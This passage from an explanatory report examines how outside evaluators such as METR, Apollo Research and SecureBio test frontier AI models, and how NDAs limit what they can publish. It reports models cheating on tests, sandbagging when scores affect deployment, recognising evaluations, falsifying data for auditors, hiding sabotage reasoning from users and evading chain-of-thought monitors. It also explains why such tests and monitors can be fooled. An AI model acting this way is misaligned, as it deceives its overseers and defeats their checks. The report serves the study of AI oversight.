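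A slope of 0.6 is realistic for the models in the 2025 paper, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. But the gap can be much larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured that model's horizon on the older set of tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.4. The model's 50% horizon was the longest METR had measured at the time, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. A company that wants to hand work over to a model needs the higher reliability, though someone who can try an attack many times may not.

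A model can reliably succeed on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and reliably fail on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates its uncertainty with a bootstrap. It repeatedly draws a random sample from its own data (groups of related tasks, tasks within each group, and attempts at each task) and refits the curve, then reports the range that contains 95% of the results. For Opus 4.5, this range was 170 to 729 minutes. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models in a similar way. If METR picked easy tasks, every model would look better. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon.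 They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Even the trend depends on assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line. They found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, but rises almost steadily outside that range. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

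METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for early GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the best models passed through this range, where longer tasks are only slightly harder, between 2023 and early 2025. That may explain part of the rapid growth in horizons during those years. It affects comparisons between recent models less, because their horizons are well above 30 minutes.

### How closely the tasks resemble real work

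Most work is messier than METR's tasks. It depends on other people and earlier decisions, and a simple program can't check it. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

METR accepts part of this criticism. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. METR later found that performance also drops substantially when scoring covers the overall quality of the work, not just what an automatic test can check.

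Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data from actual use of its models on research tasks inside the company. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that the models could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than those forecasts predicted.

These objections are stronger against forecasts of rapid automation than against METR's reassurances. If models do worse in real work than in the test, a short horizon is even stronger evidence that a model cannot carry out a long and dangerous project. The small sample of human testers is a different problem, because errors in the human times could make models look better or worse than they are.

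### From a horizon to a conclusion about GPT-5

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 covers three threat models, meaning ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe. The model might automate AI research and development, so that AI progress speeds up dramatically. It might replicate outside human control, which METR calls rogue replication. Or it might sabotage its developers' work, for example by misleading the researchers who test it.

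GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes is most relevant to automated research and rogue replication. Both would require a model to complete long, multi-step projects, and GPT-5 often failed at tasks that take a person an afternoon. METR also had years of data on how fast horizons grow, so it could make a claim about the near future. In its next report for OpenAI, METR said it had concluded that "further incremental development" of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through either route.

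Models' time horizons would have to double a little over six times from GPT-5's to reach a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. At the 2025 paper's rate of one doubling about every seven months, this would take about three and a half years. At the faster rate of one doubling every 89 days, which METR later estimated for models since 2024, it would take about a year and a half. Nobody knows exactly what horizon would be dangerous, but GPT-5's was not close to a month, and METR could expect to test several more models before one reached it.

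This reasoning fails if the measured horizon is lower than GPT-5's true horizon. GPT-5 might have held back on purpose, OpenAI might have known a better way to prompt it, or training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. Deliberate underperformance would itself be a form of sabotage, so a low score could not rule out the third threat model. METR concluded, partly from its automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, that the model was probably not underperforming deliberately. The review also found many cases of cheating.

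For the rest, METR relied on OpenAI's answers to its assurance checklist, which the public could not examine in full. Lucas Sato of METR wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR had removed some details and exact wording of the checklist from its report, along with some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He said none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions.

METR built on this argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. METR found no changes in the model's architecture, training incentives or means of acting that would significantly alter the risk, and called the model a low-risk incremental improvement. This approach saves an evaluator from starting again with every model. However, small increments add up, so at some point METR has to reassess a model's absolute capability.

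When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, an increase of 55%. At the growth rates above, that is between two and four months of progress. The higher estimate would have brought a dangerous horizon somewhat closer without changing the conclusion.

### Where the tasks run out

METR changed the tasks because the best models were solving too many of them. The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, some because they were confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

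But METR has measured human times for only five of those 31 long tasks, and uses estimates for the rest. The revision's different choice of tasks also made progress look faster, although the models were the same. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for several newer models rose. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves.

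Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the limits of even the new tasks. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs a mix of tasks that a model can and cannot solve, because the failures set an upper limit on the estimate. If a model solved every task, an infinite horizon would fit the results best. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended.

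Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the range that METR can measure reliably. METR added an early version of the model to its chart on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR gave the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

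A time horizon of "at least 16 hours" is informative about progress but does little to show that a model is safe. METR's argument for GPT-5 depended on an upper limit, meaning that the model could not do much more than the test showed. For Mythos Preview, METR had only a lower limit, so the model's real horizon might have been 20 hours or 200.

METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. When METR added Mythos Preview, it had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

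### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

A pass is evidence of ability only if the model solved the task. METR counts an attempt as cheating, and normally as a failure, if the model exploits a flaw in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. How METR scores cheating makes little difference when cheating is rare, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent program.

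No way of scoring attempts in which a model cheats is clearly right. Counting them as failures can underestimate the model, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding them removes the most evidence from the tasks where the model cheats most, and these may be the long tasks that METR most needs.

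A model might attempt a single 16-hour task six times, with two honest successes, three cases of cheating and one honest failure. Its success rate is 33% if METR counts cheating as failure, 67% if METR discards those attempts and 83% if METR counts them as successes. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, these rates would correspond to horizons of about seven, 36 and 103 hours. A real estimate uses all the tasks together, but the same three choices affected the results for GPT-5.6 Sol even more.

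Under its usual method, METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

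The table brings these estimates together. The figures for GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 are those METR published at the times shown.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original tasks | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | METR |
| GPT-5, Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | METR |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | METR |
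| Claude Opus 4.5 (January 2026) | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5 to 66 h | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 h | – | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as success | Over 270 h | – | METR |

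METR nevertheless concluded from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It doubted that the model could fully automate AI research, and judged that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The trend is a reasonable guide to what a typical new model can do, but testing is done partly to find out whether a particular model has departed from it.

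METR was also somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and that OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught relevant incidents. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

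According to METR, a drop in visible misbehaviour counts in a model's favour only if the monitoring still works. METR wrote that evaluators cannot check this in an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Claude Opus 5.5

METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, through an API over ten business days. Instead of its large set of tasks, METR used five chosen for their relevance to AI research. It asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

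One of the five, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a constrained version of a public competition in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, competitors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024, in 82 recorded steps. A model that could find further improvements would be doing a small piece of real AI research. Another task, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning with a set of rated arguments.

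Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reports that METR found moderate improvements in Opus 5.5 over Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, but no sudden jump. On long tasks, METR saw weaknesses that a human specialist would probably avoid. It considered it unlikely that Opus 5.5 could fully automate AI research and development.

METR called the evaluation preliminary. It did not try to check whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment. Five tasks can show in detail how a model approaches research, but they cover far fewer kinds of work than 228 tasks do.

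The question about past acceleration is particularly hard to answer by testing a model, because it depends on how Anthropic's staff used AI over many months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the company's own measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), six weeks later, after a longer review with access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed most of the increase to AI. Its estimate included results from unreleased models, which METR could not have obtained by testing Opus 5.5 alone.

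In late November 2026, Opus 5.5 was still the latest model in METR's list of evaluation reports.

### Measures beyond pass and fail

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's evidence on publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026). They concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR has been trying measures without a fixed pass mark, so that a strong model can keep scoring higher.

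One measure is the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI system and a person would spend the same amount to achieve the same improvement. This spending includes the computing power for experiments. The AI is cheaper than the person below that budget and more expensive above it.

METR tried this on the ordinary NanoGPT speedrun. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% increase in speed, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimised version. The Decoder reports expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The competition's organiser thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the models' ideas, though many were not very original.

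METR has also tested people and models working together, which is closer to how companies use AI today. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

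Random assignment makes it less likely that the better researchers happened to have the better model. But the experiment compared two models, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it. It was a pilot on a single task with a clear goal, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports. An evaluator would also have to recruit people and give each a full working day, which would be difficult in the week or two that many developers allow before a release.

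## Tests for deception and for biological misuse

METR's time horizon measures what a model can do, while Apollo Research mainly studies how a model tends to behave when it has a reason to deceive the people it works for. SecureBio measures ability, as METR does, but it cannot test a model by having it carry out the dangerous task.

### Ability and tendency

In a test of ability, the evaluator tells the model what to do, gives it good tools and tries to get its best performance. One genuine success shows that the model has the ability. In a test of tendency, or propensity, the evaluator puts the model in a situation where it could misbehave, usually without asking it to, and counts how often it does.

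If a model fails a test of ability, the evaluator can improve the prompt and try again. Pushing harder is less informative in a test of tendency, because the more pressure the evaluator adds to make a well-behaved model misbehave, the less the situation resembles ordinary use. For example, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Apollo's tests found that Muse Spark, the model behind Meta's AI assistant, schemed at limited rates in realistic settings and much more often when it had a strong incentive and favourable conditions. People can reasonably disagree about which result better predicts how the model will behave with the public.

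A clean result is also weak evidence against rare misbehaviour. If a model behaves well in 300 independent runs of a scenario, its true rate of misbehaviour there could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. A company that gives the model 100,000 similar tasks a day might see up to 1,000 cases daily. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that deceives people only when it is confident nobody will notice might never do so in a test.

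### How Apollo's tests work

Many of Apollo Research's tests are for in-context scheming, where the model acquires its goal and its reason to deceive during the task. Apollo gives the model a goal and some work to do. While working, the model finds information showing that its goal conflicts with what its developers want, and Apollo checks whether it then pursues the goal covertly. In the tests of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, Apollo gave the model chances to switch off oversight, copy itself elsewhere or manipulate data. Apollo then questioned the model to see whether it would deny what it had done.

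OpenAI reports that, for GPT-5.5, Apollo Research counted a covert action when the model strategically misrepresented, left out or hid information that users or developers would consider important. "Strategically" excludes honest mistakes, so Apollo has to judge why the model gave false information as well as whether it did. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes clear cases in which GPT-5 submitted falsified measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations and broke explicit promises never to use forbidden tools. GPT-5 did such things less often than o3, and the goals in its system prompt made a significant difference.

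To test for sandbagging, Apollo compares the model's accuracy with and without a reason to do badly. Apollo might tell the model that its score will determine whether the developer deploys it. If accuracy drops only when the model has such a reason, lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

Apollo tests partly whether a model is able to carry out sabotage. It instructs the model to sabotage work in a controlled AI development setting and scores how well it does, sometimes comparing its performance with that of people who attempted the same task. If a model could not sabotage its developer's research even when told to, it would matter less whether it would try without being told.

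Apollo reports most results as the share of runs in which a behaviour occurred. It compares them with results for the developer's previous models and their pre-release checkpoints. The comparison is useful because an artificial scenario is equally artificial for every model. But it only shows whether the new model is worse than the old ones, which might also have been unsafe.

Apollo's conclusions have come to depend more on comparisons with other models. In late 2025 it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 were probably not capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex scored nearly perfectly on Apollo's sabotage tasks, above the human baselines. Overall, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol posed substantially higher risk than the models it compared them with. This is weaker reassurance than a finding that a model is incapable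 of catastrophic harm through scheming.

### Findings from April to July 2026

Apollo found little covert action in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, except when Apollo asked for a program that was impossible to write. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished that program in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Its average sabotage score was 0.67, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 for the strongest earlier checkpoints. It beat the human baseline every time on the hard sabotage tasks for which Apollo had human results.

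GPT-5.5 was also the first OpenAI model in Apollo's tests that did not sandbag on any "deferred subversion" task, where holding back now could help the model pursue a goal later. In a related test, the model had an incentive to score below 50% but still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. However, in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none of the samples without the incentive. Sometimes it named the test as one for sandbagging or deception. The result therefore shows that GPT-5.5 answers properly when it suspects that it is being tested, but gives less evidence of how it behaves when it does not.

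Muse Spark sandbagged in Apollo's assessment, dated 26 May 2026. It underperformed most when Apollo gave it an objective to pursue at all costs, told it that its score would affect deployment, and made the two conflict. It also underperformed at a statistically significant rate of 32% when Apollo gave it no objective and only described how its score would affect deployment.

Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed in any model. In its reasoning, it frequently identified scenarios as "alignment tests", named organisations such as Apollo, and gave the test as its reason for behaving well. Apollo could not determine whether this awareness had influenced the underperformance.

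In July 2026, Apollo found that an incentive to answer incorrectly did not lower GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on one sandbagging test. OpenAI reports that on another, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that misjudges a test may change its behaviour in ways the evaluator did not expect, so awareness of being tested does not always make the results look better.

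Rates of voiced awareness can differ widely between assessments of the same model. Apollo reported a rate of 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 when comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had given 22.1% three months earlier. Apollo may have used a different checkpoint or mix of tests, so these rates are best compared only within a single assessment. In early September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was still the latest model on Apollo Research's list.

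The UK AI Security Institute tried another way to find rare misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol. It first gave the model AI safety research to do and found no confirmed sabotage. It then placed the model in the middle of tasks where sabotage had already begun. The model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of these runs, the same rate as GPT-5.5. In 76% of those cases, its reasoning discussed the sabotage but its messages to the user did not. This design can reveal behaviour that might otherwise take thousands of runs to appear, but it can't show how often the model would begin sabotage by itself.

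### Why good behaviour can be weak evidence

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would deceive people in real work. Suppose also that an honest model always passes the test, while a deceptive model that does not recognise the test passes 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to about 2.4% (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, divided by the total chance of a pass, 0.82).

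If a deceptive model recognises the test 80% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 82% of the time. A pass then lowers the evaluator's estimate of the chance of deception only from 20% to 17%.

Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test helps only a little. If the model mentions half of the tests it recognises, it has still recognised the test in two-thirds of the remaining runs. A pass in one of those runs lowers the chance of deception to about 15%. Repeating the test helps more if recognition varies randomly between runs, since ten independent passes lower the chance to about 3%, but if some detail reveals the test every time, ten passes are hardly better than one.

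Real models probably fall between these cases. In Apollo and OpenAI's experiment on o3, removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions but did not make the model deceive every time. Muse Spark underperformed despite often recognising tests.

Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 because it judged that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop. Evaluation awareness is a likely reason its existing tests were not enough. Apollo had found sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. If Opus 4.6 also recognised the tests, a few more days of good behaviour would have added little evidence. The lack of an assessment is therefore not evidence that the model was safe or unsafe.

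Models' awareness that they are being tested has grown quickly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo described models that search for the grading script during a test and reason about what the grader will reward. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put awareness at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. These are different kinds of model, so the figures are only a rough guide to the trend.

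Meta investigated whether Muse Spark's awareness of being tested had affected its results. It compared runs in which the model voiced suspicion of a test with runs in which it did not, and found a statistically significant difference in three of 20 alignment evaluations. This is limited reassurance, because the model showed no awareness in some of the 20, so they could not reveal any effect, and Meta's detailed analysis covers only ten. In all three evaluations with a significant difference, the model did better when it was suspicious. In one test of whether a model admits that a question has no clear answer, it correctly held back in over 80% of suspicious runs and under 60% of the others. Meta cautions that something else, such as the particular question, could have caused both the suspicion and the better answer.

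### Possible remedies and their limits

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Muse Spark's outputs mentioned the possibility of being tested in an average of 17.6% of samples on public benchmarks, but in only 1.0% of samples on Meta's unpublished ones. Meta suggests that the model's training data may have included descriptions of the public tests, or that the internal scenarios were more realistic. If the first explanation is right, evaluators should keep their tests secret, but this would make it harder for outsiders to judge the tests' quality.

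Developers can also test models on real work instead of invented scenarios. OpenAI takes tasks from its employees' use of coding agents and has a new model redo them in simulation, which should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol across more than 54,000 such tasks. But ordinary coding work rarely gives a model a strong reason to deceive anyone, and an outside evaluator would need OpenAI's internal data to repeat the test.

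Evaluators rely heavily on the chain of thought to detect awareness and sandbagging, and Astra's is less informative than its predecessor's. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being detected. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI found these problems largely by instructing the model to hide its behaviour, so they do not show that Astra does so unprompted. However, they mean that a chain of thought with no signs of awareness or sandbagging is weaker evidence that neither occurred. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the model's reasoning, and white-box access is one candidate.

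Apollo also wants to examine models during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that evaluators can detect scheming in a finished model unless the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody can follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. A model might reveal its intentions partway through training, before it learns to hide them or further training removes the visible signs.

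In the simplest version of Apollo's proposal, the developer runs a fixed set of outside tests on intermediate checkpoints and returns the transcripts. In a more demanding version, evaluators inspect the training data and the tasks the developer rewarded the model for. They could then see whether training had rewarded deception directly.

Apollo also proposes reviewing how developers respond to warning signs. A developer that notices alarming reasoning might train the model on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds the developer may have taught the model to produce reasoning that looks good, and an evaluator who sees only the final checkpoint would not know this had happened.

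These assessments could run alongside training, so they wouldn't have to delay a release. But the training data and methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and an evaluator cannot forget an important technique after learning it. Apollo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much corrective training is too much. No one has found a real scheming model to test the method on, and a model could conceivably learn to scheme without showing it at any stage. Apollo also has an interest in the adoption of these assessments because it intends to offer them itself. Still, developers could try the simplest version now without revealing any training data.

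### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

In its eight days with GPT-5.5, SecureBio compared two checkpoints with leading closed and open-weight models and, on some tests, with human experts.

The later checkpoint did best on static tests, which ask questions about expert-level biology and topics relevant to biosecurity. It was the top model or among the top few on each, and OpenAI reports that it exceeded all the expert human scores. That is impressive, but experts often do poorly on specialised questions outside their own work. For example, OpenAI gave its own test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures to 12 experts with PhDs and set the threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was only 36.4%.

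The results were less conclusive when the model carried out tasks as an agent. GPT-5.5 performed strongly on ABC-Bench but did not surpass models already on the market. On ABLE, it matched them after SecureBio corrected for the model's many refusals.

Correcting for refusals by scoring a model only on the tasks it attempted can be misleading. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 tasks and solves 30 of the other 40. Its raw score is 30%, and its score on attempted tasks is 75%. If it refused mainly the most dangerous tasks, neither figure measures how well it could do them.

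SecureBio's staff also held open-ended conversations with the checkpoints. The models consistently recognised high-risk requests and gave brief, high-level direction instead of detailed practical help. They could also reconcile conflicting research and plan experiments comparable to an ambitious postdoctoral project. SecureBio found that the models' guardrails were stronger than those of OpenAI's previous leading model but still had blind spots on dual-use topics, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or cause harm.

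SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around these guardrails. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained "a critical biosecurity consideration". OpenAI had other specialists try to defeat its biological safeguards. With sustained effort, they got the model to give answers it should have refused, but a separate classifier caught the serious cases. OpenAI says its final safeguards blocked all the serious methods those testers found, but other methods may exist.

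CAISI reached a milder conclusion about GPT-5.5's abilities. It tested whether the model could help biology experts in hypothetical national security scenarios, using both the reduced-refusal checkpoint and one representative of the launch version. It found no sign of a broad increase in relevant capabilities over a helpful-only version of GPT-5. The two assessments are compatible, because a model that is no more dangerous than an older unrestricted one can still be useful to an expert planning harm.

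Biology tests are also unreliable if the model deliberately underperforms. Meta tested Muse Spark for this by telling it that a high score on chemistry and biology questions could lead to its shutdown. Average scores fell by about four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant on two of six sets of questions. When Meta told the model to underperform, scores fell by about 32 points, so deliberate underperformance could substantially distort a biology test. This matters little for tasks on which GPT-5.5 outscored every expert, but more for those on which it only matched other models.

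Real-world harm is hard to estimate even from an accurate score. SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with experts and other models, but the risk depends on how much more a malicious person could achieve with the model than with textbooks, search engines and existing AI. Someone with good advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Errors also accumulate, so a person with a 90% chance of succeeding at each of ten necessary steps has only about a 35% chance of completing all ten. A model could matter much more than its average score suggests if it improved the weakest step, but might hardly matter if it improved only the easy ones. To measure directly how much a model helps, researchers would have to compare people working in a laboratory with and without it, on safe tasks that require similar skills.

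## Contracts, confidentiality and the right to publish

Before OpenAI shares confidential information with an outside assessor, the assessor signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what it can tell others. These limits extend to the assessor's own results, so it may need OpenAI's permission to publish them.

### What an NDA covers

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts for pre-deployment testing. It called them illustrative, so other contracts may differ. Under these excerpts, confidential information includes OpenAI's technology, research, finances and products, all output from an unreleased model, any work the assessor produces by using that model, and the terms of the contract itself. The scores from a test run on an unreleased model are OpenAI's confidential information, even if the assessor designed the test.

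The assessor may still use its work for research and publication if the use is not commercial, the text does not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and OpenAI approves the text in writing before publication.

The assessor does not have to keep information secret if it was already public, if the assessor already had it, or if someone else was free to share it with the assessor. Under one excerpt, the duty of secrecy also ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and does not cover non-commercial research on the publicly released version of an OpenAI model.

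How much an assessor can publish depends heavily on what counts as an unreleased model. OpenAI includes every version and snapshot that the general public does not have on the day the assessor wants to publish. The assessor may be free to publish results for the launch version at launch, but results for early checkpoints and the version without refusals can stay confidential because customers never get those versions. Results for a model that OpenAI judged too dangerous to release could also stay confidential. The public would have a strong interest in those results, but for two years under one excerpt, and perhaps longer under others, the assessor would need OpenAI's permission to publish them.

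### Four powers over what the public learns

A developer may be able to refuse access, check a text for secrets, redact parts of it, or block it altogether.

A developer can refuse an evaluator access before there is any text to dispute. Outside evaluation is mostly voluntary, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can walk away without penalty. The evaluator therefore has little bargaining power. The developer can also refuse access to its next model, whatever the contract for the current one allows.

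A developer that reviews a draft only for secrets might point out a detail of the training method that the evaluator did not realise was sensitive. The evaluator then decides how to rewrite the passage. The rewrite rarely affects a conclusion about risk.

A developer with the power to redact can remove the passage. How much this matters depends on what the passage contained. According to Sato, the cuts to METR's report on GPT-5 included some context about the interim report that METR had sent OpenAI six days before the release. That context might have interested readers who wanted to know what OpenAI had learned from METR before launching the model.

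A developer with the power to block publication can suppress a conclusion or a whole report. If nothing is published, readers cannot tell whether a report was blocked or the evaluation never happened.

In practice these powers overlap. A developer that redacts all the evidence for a conclusion comes close to blocking it, and a developer that reviews a report for secrets can veto it if the evaluator must wait for written approval. OpenAI's contract excerpts require such approval, so on paper OpenAI holds a veto, the strongest of the four powers.

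OpenAI describes its use of this power more narrowly, as a review for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It cites METR's and Irregular's reports on GPT-5 and Apollo's report on o1 as examples of work published after such a review. But accuracy is a broader ground for objection than confidentiality. Besides correcting plain errors such as a wrong date, a company could call a judgement inaccurate because it disagreed with it, such as "the model was probably not underperforming on purpose".

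Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose narrower terms, under which the developer would see the report before publication but could redact only defined kinds of sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. This statement is useful only if the developer cannot redact it. METR included such a statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

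To limit developers' power to refuse access, Charnock and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on the evaluator's access rights before work begins, along with a procedure for requesting more access. A developer that refused a request would have to explain why. This would help an evaluator who found something unexpected partway through, but it would not require developers to invite evaluators at all.

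### METR's notes on independence

METR attached a "note on independence" to its report on GPT-5 in August 2025 and to its next two reports for OpenAI, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had worked under a standard NDA, and because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to review and approve the text. Lawyers would naturally check for trade secrets, but the need to protect sensitive information is a weaker explanation for involving the communications team, which manages the company's public image. That team may simply have been coordinating the launch.

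In a footnote to its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's review was meant to catch confidential material, not to approve or reject conclusions about safety. METR says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review, and made no other change it considered problematic. It was also free to publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that is now public. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

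The informal understanding is the weak point because METR could not have enforced it. It might hold for many routine reports and fail the first time METR reached a conclusion that threatened a launch. METR's three reports with these notes all reached broadly reassuring conclusions about catastrophic risk, so they do not show whether the understanding would hold in that case.

There is some evidence that OpenAI tolerates criticism. It approved METR's account of how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, as well as a footnote about OpenAI's right to block conclusions. A company that wanted only flattering reports would probably have objected to both. But a company can accept embarrassing details much more easily than a finding that its model is too dangerous to release.

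If METR is honest about how the review went, a reader of such a report can infer that the published conclusions are its own. Other researchers can check some of its measurements by running similar tests on the released model. However, a reader cannot infer that METR would have been able to publish the opposite conclusion. The report might also omit concerns that rested on confidential information, so the absence of a warning does not show that METR had no further concerns.

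For GPT-5.6 Sol, this limit affected the most important part of the report. METR did not consider its own time horizon estimates robust, so it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. If those scores had been alarming and OpenAI had kept them secret, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing its conclusion. METR could still have published its three time horizons, but readers would have had little idea how to interpret them.

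### Why some review is reasonable

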